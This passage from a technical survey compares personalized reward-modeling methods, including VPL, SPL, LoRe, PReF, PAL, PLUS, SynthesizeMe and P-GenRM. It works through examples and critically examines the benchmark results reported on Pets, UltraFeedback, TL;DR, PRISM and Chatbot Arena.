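According to Kim and Kim, clear evidence about a user leads to a large adjustment, and weak evidence leaves the reward close to one that ignores the user. No explicit rule links the adjustment to $\sigma$, so the model has to learn this behavior in training. On the data with four types, reversing a quarter of the preference pairs lowered SPL's score only from 61.6% to 61.4%. Without the adjustable connection, SPL scored 58.1% on the noisy data. These results support the connection's value when labels are unreliable, but they don't directly measure whether $z$ has less influence for users the model is uncertain about.

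With the larger of the two Llama models, the shares of choices that each method predicted correctly were:

| Method | Pets | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| VPL | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| SPL | 100.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

SPL avoided collapse at every weight tested and needed about 1% to 2% more computing time than VPL. Its advantage is clear with four user types and small with two. Kim and Kim's figures are not comparable with those of Poddar and colleagues. A pooled model cannot reach 62% on pairs where two equally common user types always disagree, so Kim and Kim's version of the data probably includes many pairs on which the two types agree.

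It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the swap loss. It did not prevent collapse when used alone with the larger model. Removing it from the full method lowered that model's score by only 0.1 percentage points, but lowered the smaller model's by about 3. Reshaping the distribution seems to matter more consistently, although that step also uses the swapped pairs.

Accuracy also depends on the number of choices. The main experiments gave the encoder up to eight pairs. When Kim and Kim supplied only two to four, the smaller model's accuracy with SPL fell from 61.6% to 58.1%. That was only about one point above the pooled model, even though each simulated user cared about a single quality.

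### A stored vector for each known user

A developer can also do without an encoder and train a separate vector for each person in the data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, store these vectors in a table. In one version, the entry for user $u$ is

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u,$$

where $e_0$ is shared by everyone and $o_u$ is that person's own offset. In another, each entry is a weighted combination of a small set of shared vectors, so the table holds only a few weights per person. The model receives the entry as if it were some extra words in front of the prompt.

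Li and colleagues have no separate reward model. They train the table and the policy together with DPO, using each preference pair twice:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{DPO}}(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(e_0).$$

The first loss fits the policy to the person who made the choice, and the second fits the shared vector $e_0$ to everyone's choices. A person who was not in the training data gets $e_0$, so they receive the answers of an ordinary pooled model. The model can take a written description of their preferences as input, but their choices have no effect until the developer trains a new entry for them.

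Li and colleagues took ten annotators from the TL;DR summaries and replaced their real preferences with artificial ones: seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty output as correct because the artificial preference set no minimum length, but a real person who likes brevity would presumably want some text. With the shared vector, the model wrote the long summaries that the majority preferred, so a newcomer who preferred short ones would also have received long ones.

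They also tested the method on PRISM, with ten users from the training data and ten new ones. Its answers won 62% to 66% of comparisons against a DPO model given the same written information about each user. This is weak evidence for the stored vectors. There were only 76 comparisons, ties counted as wins for both sides, and the judge was GPT-4o, which predicted individual PRISM participants' favorites poorly in the later PRISM-X study. Also, any improvement for the ten new users could not have come from their own choices. A version without the written information won 51% on the same users, though it won 65% in a larger test with 70 users.

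An encoder can work better than a stored vector for a new user because it has learned a general procedure for inferring preferences from choices. But it applies the same procedure to everybody, so it may be wrong about someone unlike the people in its training data. A stored vector is fitted directly to one person, which requires further training whenever a user joins or their preferences change.

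*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its encoder, trained with SPL's swap loss, makes a first estimate of $z$ from a person's survey answers. The system then keeps the shared networks fixed and adjusts $z$ in 100 small steps to fit the same answers better, with a penalty for moving far from the first estimate.

The encoder was tested on real people, using World Values Survey answers from 5,652 respondents in the US and UK. For respondents outside the training data, a person's own vector predicted their remaining answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately than another respondent's vector did. This difference shows that the decoder uses $z$, but it probably overstates the practical benefit, because a stranger's vector can be worse than no information. On a second survey of 858 Americans, the benefit of knowing the person was small for every method tested.

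Xu and colleagues also used the encoder's uncertainty to choose questions for the World Values Survey respondents. With answers to about eight of 131 possible questions, a language model steered by the inferred vector achieved 94% of the accuracy gain from the full questionnaire. The questions asked directly about subjects such as religion and immigration, so the answers may reveal more about a person's values than choices between chatbot answers do. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a vector inferred from survey answers would also steer a model well on concrete dilemmas.

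## Building each user's reward from shared components

In VPL, a neural network determines how the user vector changes an answer's score, and it can learn almost any relationship between the two. Reward factorization allows only a weighted sum. All users share a few reward components, each of which scores answers on one quality, and each user has a weight for every component:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V\, w_u.$$

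Here $e(x,y)$ is the embedding of the prompt and answer, a list of $D$ numbers. The matrix $V$ has $D$ rows and $K$ columns and converts the embedding into $K$ component scores. The vector $w_u$ holds the user's $K$ weights. Developers train $V$ on many people's choices, so only the weights have to be learned from the user's own choices. Some methods compute the component scores with a neural network instead of a matrix, but still add them up using the user's weights.

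Recommender systems use the same idea. A table of customers' film ratings is mostly empty, but a system can estimate the missing ratings by assuming that a few underlying qualities explain everyone's tastes. No table could list every answer a language model might write, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computes the component scores from the text.

### An example with two components

Suppose the components are brevity and evidence. Answer A is short but thinly supported, and scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for evidence. Answer B is longer and better supported, and scores 0.3 and 1.0. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the rewards are

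$$r(A) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76, \qquad r(B) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.44.$$

The gap is 0.32, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this user picks A with probability 0.58. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the same component scores give rewards of 0.34 and 0.86, and the probability of picking A is 0.37.

Fitting a new user means finding the weights that make the user's choices most probable, which is an ordinary logistic regression with $K$ unknowns. LoRe's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward model for one user would have 4,096 unknowns, while a model with six shared components has six. For 1,000 users, sharing components reduces the total from about 4.1 million numbers to about 31,000, most of which are in $V$.

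Even with few unknowns, it can take many choices to learn a user's preferences. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be either of the two people above. If they pick A, the probability that they are the one who favors brevity rises only to 61%, because either person might have picked A. It would take about 34 choices between similar pairs to be 95% sure which person they are. If all the component scores were five times as large, people would choose more consistently, and about two choices would be enough.

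Different sets of components can produce the same rewards. For example, weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on evidence give the same rewards as weights of 0.5 on their sum and 0.3 on their difference. Training can therefore produce components that predict choices well but match no quality a person would name. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their learned components by comparing the answers that scored highest and lowest on each. Some labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled the traits they had built into their simulated users.

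### Opposite tastes and the sign of a weight

Non-negative weights on a single component cannot represent two users with opposite tastes. If brevity is the only component, the gap between A and B is $0.6w$, and the predicted probability of picking A is $\sigma(0.6w)$, which is at least 50% for every $w \geq 0$. The model can describe a user who likes short answers, but it can at best treat a user who likes long answers as indifferent, with $w=0$. If the weights must also add up to 1, as in LoRe, every user has $w=1$ and the model is a pooled one.

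A negative weight solves the problem, since $w=-1$ gives a 35% probability of picking A. Adding a second component that scores length, equal to the negative of the brevity score, also solves it. With weights $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on length, the reward is $2w-1$ times the brevity score, and $2w-1$ can be positive or negative.

Likewise, with more components, if all of them score A above B, no user with non-negative weights can prefer B. This restriction matters little when a method learns its components from data, because $K+1$ components with non-negative weights that add up to 1 can reproduce any bounded range of signed weights on $K$ components. It matters more when a developer fixes the components in advance. For example, non-negative weights on scores for brevity, politeness and accuracy cannot represent a user who wants a long and blunt answer.

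Barreto et al. and Shenfeld et al. allow negative weights, while Bose et al. require non-negative ones. This constraint suits PersonalLLM, where the simulated users' weights are non-negative by construction.

### Learning the components

LoRe freezes the network of a pretrained reward model and trains $V$ on that network's embeddings, together with a set of weights for each training user. It uses the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged within each user and then summed over users so that users with many comparisons don't dominate. For a new user, LoRe keeps $V$ fixed and fits only the weights.

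Bose and colleagues tested this on 1,000 new simulated users from PersonalLLM, with nine preference pairs from each. In the setting where users differed most, LoRe predicted 93.3% of their held-out choices and a pooled model predicted 86.4%. Real annotators were harder to predict. On TL;DR summaries, Bose and colleagues trained the components on 20 annotators and adapted to 20 others using 50 choices from each. With 100 pairs from each training annotator, LoRe reached 66.2% and the pooled model 60.0%. With 150 pairs, the pooled model improved to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%, so part of LoRe's lead at 100 pairs came from the pooled model having too little data.

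LoRe's most striking result was on PRISM, where it scored 71.0% on 643 new users with about four examples each, ten points above the pooled model. This is also its least secure result, because LoRe's preprocessing is known to have contained an error, and when Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran LoRe on PRISM in *One Adapts to Any*, it scored 63.1% on new users, about a point below their pooled model.

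Barreto and colleagues independently developed the same factorization under the name reward features. (The conference version, from December 2025, is titled *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*.) They train the whole network on choices labeled by user, whereas LoRe trains only a layer on top. For their main tests, they defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and created users who like or dislike each one. The model saw only the users' choices and had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their other choices correctly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt.

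Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the components need user labels at all, by training an ordinary pooled model and refitting its final layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original pooled model. They conclude that a model trained without distinguishing users does not learn the features on which users differ. Another possible reason is that a full final layer has far more weights to fit from ten choices than the 32 in their own method.

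Barreto and colleagues also tried a setting where nobody had designed the features. Eight or ten existing reward models stood in for users, and each was held out in turn as the new user. After 50 choices from the new user, reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. But they had removed every example on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority, so the test shows how the method performs where disagreement is common.

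### Choosing informative questions

PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, reduces the number of choices a new user has to make by selecting which pairs they see. In the two-component example, A and B differ by (0.6, −0.8). A user with weights (0.8, 0.6), who values both qualities, would be indifferent between them, and so would a user with weights (−0.8, −0.6), who dislikes both. More questions like this one would never distinguish the two users, but a choice between a short, well-supported answer and a long, unsupported one would.

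PReF finds such questions by keeping a running record of what it has learned:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^\top.$$

Here $d_s$ is the difference in component scores between the two answers in question $s$, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user picks the first, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Each question adds information along its own direction $d_s$, and adds the most when $p_s$ is close to 1/2. PReF next chooses the question with the largest $d^\top H^{-1} d$, which lies in the direction where earlier questions gave the least information. It can also steer a language model to write two answers that differ in that direction. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

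Training the components is harder than fitting a new user, because it means learning the components and everyone's weights at once. Different random starting points can lead to quite different results. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a standard matrix decomposition of the table of users and choices, and penalize large weights. Removing either step made the results more variable. The decomposition needs several people's choices on the same pairs, which PRISM lacks, so they used a language model to simulate 50 judgments per prompt.

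For their main test, they learned components from 84 simulated users, each with two traits from a list that included wanting long or short answers, and then recruited 28 human volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set their weights. Without being told that the task had changed, the volunteers then made 15 more choices, each between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and a version of it adapted to their weights. The adapted answers won 67% of these comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is direct evidence that people preferred the adapted answers, but weaker evidence that the weights captured individual preferences, because no volunteer saw answers adapted to someone else's weights and some changes might have pleased nearly everyone.

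Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with VPL on the simulated users. After 5 answers from a new user, PReF scored 77 out of 100 and VPL scored 78. After 20 answers, PReF scored 85 and VPL scored 80. The paper's text describes these scores as ranking accuracy, but a caption calls them win rates. PReF may have gained more from the extra answers because it refits the weights, whereas VPL applies a fixed procedure to whatever choices it receives.

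### Preferred points and similar users

PAL, a method that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, represents a user as a point in the same space as the answers. The closer an answer is to the user's point $z_u$, the higher its reward:

$$r_u(x,y) = -\lVert f(x,y) - z_u \rVert^2,$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the answer's position. Expanding the square shows how this relates to a weighted sum. The reward equals $2 f(x,y)^\top z_u - \lVert f(x,y)\rVert^2$, plus a term that is the same for every answer and cancels in any comparison. The user's point therefore acts as a set of signed weights, alongside one extra component that counts equally for everyone.

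That extra component lets the model represent a preference for moderation. On a length scale from 0 to 1, a user whose point is at 0.5 prefers a medium answer to a very short or very long one. A weight on length alone cannot represent this preference, since it always favors one extreme. A factorized model can represent it only if it learns a separate component that peaks at medium length.

In PAL, Chen and colleagues learn a few prototype points and place every user at a weighted average of them, so a new user again needs only a few weights. Bose and colleagues point out that a second version of PAL, in which the user's point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their own factorization. PAL has had mixed results in other researchers' tests. In Bose and colleagues' tests, it beat the pooled model by about five points on new TL;DR annotators but fell two points behind it on PRISM. In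 Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, it reached only 61 out of 100 after 20 answers.

CoPL (Choi et al., 2025) uses data from similar users more directly. It builds a graph linking people to the answers they chose or rejected, then passes information along the links so that people with similar choices get similar user vectors. A new user's vector combines the vectors of existing users who made similar choices. This can help when each person has made few choices, because two people who share no answers may still be connected through a third. However, it requires some overlap in what people have judged, and datasets such as PRISM have almost none. CoPL's reward is not a weighted sum of shared components, so its user vectors cannot be read as weights.

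### Trained starting weights

With only four or five choices from a user, the fitted weights depend heavily on the starting weights. Meta Reward Modeling, a method from Cai and colleagues, learns these starting weights. Suppose they are (0.5, 0.5) in the two-component example and a new user picks B over A. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 0.5, moves the weights to (0.36, 0.69). During training, the method takes such a step on a tenth of each user's choices and tests the resulting weights on the rest. It then adjusts the starting weights and the components so that the step leads to better predictions.

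The method also gives more influence to users it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss by a factor that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the loss passes a threshold, set near the median in the main experiments.

Cai and colleagues reran several earlier methods on TL;DR and PRISM. The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, in Bose and colleagues' original tests and in the rerun. For TL;DR, each training annotator supplied 100 pairs.

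| Method | TL;DR, original | TL;DR, rerun | PRISM, original | PRISM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 57.3 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Pooled model | 60.0 | 67.8 | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| VPL | 62.1 | 67.7 | 58.2 | 64.0 |
| PAL | 64.9 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| LoRe | 66.2 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 63.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | – | 69.0 | – | 64.9 |

The two teams' TL;DR scores for the pretrained reward model differ by five points even though neither team trained it further, so they probably prepared the data differently. In the rerun, the pooled model improved more on TL;DR than any other method, reducing LoRe's lead over it from 6.2 points to 0.8. Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 1.2 points on TL;DR and 0.7 on PRISM. Cai and colleagues' headline results, 69.6% and 65.2%, show larger gains, but they used a newer pretrained model for these than for the other methods.

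Some of the small gain may come from better shared components rather than from knowing the user. On PRISM, the method adapts to each person with a single step at a learning rate of 0.001, which may leave the weights close to where they started. When Cai and colleagues instead fitted each user's weights independently, accuracy on new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points when they removed the extra influence of badly predicted users.

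The paper also reports accuracy for the tenth of new users for whom each method was least accurate. On PRISM, its own method scored 37.9% for this group, which is below chance. Each user has only a few test dialogues, so some would score below 50% by bad luck even if the model's underlying accuracy were the same for everyone. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model predicted the opposite of these users' preferences.

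Using more than two components made little difference in these tests. Shenfeld and colleagues, who also used PRISM prompts, saw improvement up to about six components. Their judgments came mostly from simulated users, and each new user supplied 40, whereas the real participants gave only a handful each. Additional components can help only if a user has given enough judgments to fit the additional weights.

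### Keeping the uncertainty about the weights

Most of these methods produce one set of weights per user, whether it is based on three choices or three hundred. Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, also tracks how uncertain the estimate is. Like VPL, it uses an encoder, which here turns each of the user's choices into its own normal distribution. VRF then multiplies these distributions together, so clearer choices count for more and each further choice reduces the uncertainty. For example, if one choice gives a distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.45.

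All users share the same components, and each component also has a distribution in this space. VRF gives a component more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's, comparing both center and spread. A new user's weights come from one pass through the encoder, with no fitting. Users with few recorded choices benefit from patterns the components have learned from other users.

Lee and colleagues also change the loss, so that a pair counts for less when the components disagree about it:

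$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the usual reward gap, the weighted average of the gaps on each component, and $s^2$ is the weighted variance of those gaps. If the component scores for A and B were ten times larger than in the example, the gaps would be 6 in favor of A on brevity and 8 in favor of B on evidence. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the ordinary formula gives a 96% probability of picking A, while this formula gives 71%.

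The adjustment only partly reflects uncertainty about the user. It depends on how widely the weights are spread, which can happen because the system has little data on the user or because the user cares about several things. Someone who has shown in hundreds of choices that they value brevity and evidence equally would get the same discount as a newcomer with the same weights.

Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than a pooled model, VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, TL;DR and PRISM, for both training users and new ones. All the methods compared used a small language model (0.6 billion parameters).

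### What the theory guarantees

Park and colleagues prove how far a policy tuned to a learned reward can fall short of the best policy for that user. Suppose $m$ users each make $n$ choices. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small regularization term, the shortfall is at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{K S}{mn} + \frac{K}{n}}.$$

The first term is the error in the shared components. It shrinks as the total number of choices grows, whoever makes them. $S$ measures how complicated the reward models are. When $V$ is a matrix, $S$ grows with $DK + mK$, the number of entries in $V$ and in everyone's weights. If each user had a separate model, $S$ would grow with $mD$. Sharing components therefore gives the same saving as in the count of 31,000 numbers against 4.1 million. The second term is the error in one user's weights, and only that user's choices reduce it. The factor $C$ is large when the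 training pairs include few answers like those the best policy would give.

The same bound holds for a new user who makes $n$ choices after the components have been trained. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about $C\sqrt{K/n}$. A user has to make four times as many choices to halve that minimum, however much data other people have supplied.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions. Each user's true reward must be exactly a weighted sum of $K$ shared components. The training users must also differ in every direction the components allow. If they all cared equally about evidence, the developer could not learn from their choices how to adapt to someone who cares more or less about it. Park and colleagues also assume that any two sets of components that fit the data equally well are the same apart from a rotation, and that there is enough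 data to estimate how the component scores vary together. The guarantees apply to a cautious form of tuning, in which the developer picks the policy that does best under the least favorable reward consistent with the data.

Park and colleagues also extend the analysis to clusters of users, with one reward shared within each cluster. The number of clusters determines the balance between bias and variance.

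Barreto and colleagues ask a different question, which is how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. For a given model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta).$$

$W$ is the average variance of the loss within one user's choices, and $B$ is the variance between users' average losses. More choices per user reduce the effect of $W$ but do not change $B$.

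For example, if $W=0.04$, $B=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.043 for 100 users with 100 choices each. Unlimited choices from the same 100 users would lower it only to 0.042. Spreading the original 10,000 choices over 1,000 users would lower it to 0.011, and spreading them over 10,000 users, with one choice each, would lower it to 0.006.

Based on this bound alone, the best design would be to ask as many people as possible one question each. Barreto and colleagues present it as a guide to the tradeoff, and acknowledge that recruiting so many raters may not be feasible. Even if it were, the bound only covers how well the training loss reflects the true loss, and a model can have an accurately measured loss and still be poor. A developer needs several choices from the same person to separate lasting differences in taste from noise and to learn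 which preferences go together.

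## Describing the user in words

Most reward models are built on language models, so a developer can describe a user in words instead of using a user vector or a list of component weights. The reward is still $r(x,y,z)$, as in VPL, but $z$ is now text that comes before the prompt and the answer. This text can be a short profile or a record of the user's past choices.

Putting a user's past choices in the prompt requires no summarizing, but it makes the input long, and the model may respond to the subject matter of those choices rather than to what the user liked about the answers. Barreto and colleagues tried this without success. A written profile can leave out irrelevant details if the model writing it can identify them.

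### Learning to write useful profiles

In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe the user in words. In their method, PLUS, a summarizer uses two to four of the user's past choices to write a profile of at most 50 or 100 words. A reward model then uses the profile to score an answer to a prompt.

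PLUS rewards the summarizer with the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the user's actual choice when given the profile, as in the first term of VPL's objective. It has no fixed standard for a good profile.

In Nam and colleagues' version of the Pets dataset, half the users prefer text about cats and half prefer text about dogs. One profile from the trained summarizer describes a user "interested in information about cat behavior and properties". If the reward model, given this profile, scores an answer about cats at 1 and an answer about dogs at −1, it predicts that the user picks the cat answer with probability 0.88. If the user did pick it, the summarizer's reward is ln 0.88, or −0.13. Replacing "cat" with "dog" in the profile should reverse the ranking. Before training, the summarizer also wrote profiles that mentioned a taste for "short, factual information", which fit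 either kind of user. If both answers score the same under such a profile, the probability is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69, so training favors profiles that name the animal.

VPL can adjust its encoder directly from the prediction error because $z$ is a list of numbers. PLUS writes its profiles in words, and the error can't be passed back through them, so it uses reinforcement learning to make the summarizer more likely to write profiles like those that earned high rewards. PLUS alternates between updating the summarizer and the reward model. *RLPF* (2024) describes an earlier method that rewards a summarizer when a fixed language model correctly predicts the user's next activity from the summary.

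On UltraFeedback data with two types of simulated user, PLUS predicted 69.4% of choices, against 58.1% for a pooled model and 58.4% for VPL. Training both the summarizer and the reward model was essential. Accuracy was 59.9% with an untrained summarizer, and 59.3% with a larger reward model and profiles written by GPT-4o. A reward model given the user's true type in words scored 69.1%, so the profiles seem to have captured nearly everything relevant. With four types, PLUS scored 62.1%, about halfway between the pooled model (53.5%) and the model given the true type (70.6%).

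PLUS also works without rejected answers. With only the answers that users had chosen, it still reached 68.3% on the two-type data.

### The 25% and 72% results

In their abstract, Nam and colleagues claim a 25% improvement over the best earlier personalized reward model when users and topics are new. The closest experiment uses the Pets data again. They trained each model on cats and dogs, then tested it on users who prefer either birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.7% of choices, compared with 72.5% for a reward model with past choices in its input and 44.8% for VPL. PLUS's lead over the second-best of the three is 21 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms, neither of which matches the claimed 25%. The result shows that the reward model can apply a profile to animals that weren't in its training data, but these artificial users differ in only one respect.

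PRISM's real users were much harder to predict. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 of them and tested on new conversations, both from the same people and from 308 others:

| Reward model | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional Preference Learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past choices in the input | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Profile from an untrained summarizer | 61.3% | 62.3% |
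| PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| User's own ratings of what matters | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS narrowly did best for known users but scored three points below the pooled model for new users. Distributional Preference Learning, which gives each answer a range of scores but has no information about the user, did best for new users. Nam and colleagues blame PRISM's small size relative to the variety of its users.

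The 72% figure is the share of comparisons won by answers written with a PLUS profile. GPT-4o answered two prompts from each of the 308 new users, once with the user's profile and once without. A reward model, rather than the users, judged the answers. It takes as input the user's own ratings, from 0 to 100, of how much they care about qualities such as creativity and safety. According to the table's last row, a model of this kind predicts about 62% of new users' real choices, no better than the pooled model. Some of the personalized answers also mentioned how important safety is to the user, which such a judge might reward.

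The win rate shows that profiles changed GPT-4o's answers in a direction the judge favors, but not that users preferred the changed answers or that each profile suited its own user better than another user's profile would have. Many of the PRISM profiles describe a preference for detailed, balanced or well-supported answers, which most people might like.

Nam and colleagues also tested the profiles on the PRISM participants' real choices, asking GPT-4o which of two existing answers a new user had preferred. GPT-4o was right 65.9% of the time without the profile and 72.1% of the time with it. The later model GPT-4.1 was right about 74% of the time either way. One possible explanation is that the profiles contained general guidance about good answers, which helped GPT-4o but added nothing new for GPT-4.1, the stronger judge.

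### Testing a profile on other choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) checks each user's profile against choices that were not used to create it, because one choice has many possible explanations. Someone who picks a short, friendly answer over a long, formal one may care about the length, the tone or neither.

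SynthesizeMe sets aside some of the user's choices for testing. For each of the others, a language model explains which answer the user might prefer and makes a prediction, and the method discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It does this for ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that lead to the best predictions on the choices it set aside. The language model then writes a profile of the user from these explanations. A second round of the same check selects past choices to include as examples alongside the profile.

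The check is weak when a user has made few choices. If it used three choices, a set of explanations no better than chance would predict all three correctly one time in eight, and at least one of ten such independent sets would do so 74% of the time. The median user from Chatbot Arena in Ryan and colleagues' tests had seven preference pairs in total.

The tests used 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. Ryan and colleagues kept only prompts that seemed open to personalization and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the judge, different information about each user:

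| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Running notes modeled on ChatGPT's memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Profile | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Profile and selected past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |

With this judge, all of the improvement comes from the selected choices. The profile's small negative effect may be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1 point on PRISM. Profiles helped more with a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, when it wrote them using instructions that Ryan and colleagues had refined with the 70B model. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with the profile alone, and to 61.6% with both the profile and examples.

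A pooled reward model trained on data from the same platforms beat all of these judges. The 70B version scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding profiles and examples changed the scores to 72.2% and 63.4%, differences well within the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges that a developer cannot train.

### From preferences to scoring criteria

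SynthesizeMe writes one profile per user, but the same person may want a brief answer while driving and a long one when discussing philosophy. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes new criteria for every prompt. The model first generates a description of the user in the current situation, based on three of their past choices and any preferences they have stated. It then lists weighted criteria and scores each answer against them.

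For one user who asked for music recommendations, the method gave 30 of 100 points to helpful, specific suggestions, 20 to accuracy and 15 to clarity. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it gave 30 points to helpfulness and depth, 25 to accuracy and nuance, 20 to clarity, and 15 to a new criterion, philosophical engagement. The criteria fit the two questions, but nearly everyone wants helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which receive 65 points in the first case and 75 in the second. Only the remaining points and the details of each criterion can distinguish this user from others.

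P-GenRM first learns by imitating evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$0.5 \times \text{coverage} + 1.0 \times \text{correctness}.$$

Correctness is 1 if the answer the user chose gets the higher score, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's explicit preferences. This is meant to teach the model to infer such preferences for users who never state them. If the training data don't include a statement of a user's preferences, a language model writes one based on the user's choices. The last stage of training adds more of the pairs that are difficult for the model.

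On Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the 8B version of P-GenRM scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, while a pooled reward model of the same size scored 67.2% and 63.3%. The reported average improvement of 2.31% matches P-GenRM's average lead, in percentage points, over a reward model trained with SynthesizeMe profiles, across both datasets and two model sizes. The leads on Chatbot Arena were 2.9 and 1.4 points and could be due to chance, since the results there have standard errors of about 2 points. The PRISM leads of about 2.5 points are less likely to be due to chance.

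A further gain of 3% comes from scoring each answer many times. P-GenRM writes $m$ sets of criteria for the user, since any one reading of three choices may be wrong, and also scores the answer according to the preferences of $n$ similar users. To find them, it sorts descriptions of users' preferences into 50 clusters and looks for the nearest neighbors within the user's cluster. The final score is

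$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s'_j(y),$$

where $s_i$ are the scores based on the user's own preferences and $s'_j$ are those based on similar users' preferences. The formula adds two averages, so the neighbors together count as much as the user does, however many there are. If the user's own criteria average 7 for answer A and 6 for B, while the neighbors' average 5 and 7, B wins by 13 to 12.

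| Scores per answer | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The best combination improves on a single score by an average of 3 percentage points. Most of this gain is available without other users, since 32 scores from the user's own preferences do almost as well. Adding similar users mainly reduces computation, from 32 scores to 24. Increasing the number of similar users from 8 to 16 removes the whole gain, perhaps because the additional users are less similar.

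The method's accuracy also depends on how many past choices it has from each user. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth did not help.

### Learning from a writing sample

If a user has made no choices, a reward model may still be able to use something they have written. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name that takes one text by a person and two candidate texts. The model writes an analysis of the person's style and scores each candidate by how closely it matches that style.

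Li, Chen and colleagues built training pairs by treating authorship as a sign of preference. The better text in each pair was another piece by the same author, or a copy with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text was by a different author or was generated by a language model, either as a loosely related text or as an imitation of the author's style. They first trained the scoring model on analyses written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scoring the better text higher.

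The 7B version chose correctly in about 94% of pairs from five authors who were not in the training data, up from about 77% before training. It scored 92.3% on kinds of writing it had not trained on, such as chat logs. Giving it three samples instead of one improved these results by at most half a percentage point. Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well with no special training.

Recognizing an author's style is a different task from predicting which answer that author would choose, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that one sample reveals more about preferences than several choices do. PersRM-R1 suits users who want a draft in their own voice, but someone who writes long, informal emails may still want short, formal answers from an assistant.

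### Can users correct a profile?

Nam and colleagues present readable profiles as an advantage over vectors. They suggest that users could edit a profile or remove its contents, but they did not test this. PLUS, SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM were all developed on existing datasets, so the people in those datasets never saw their profiles.

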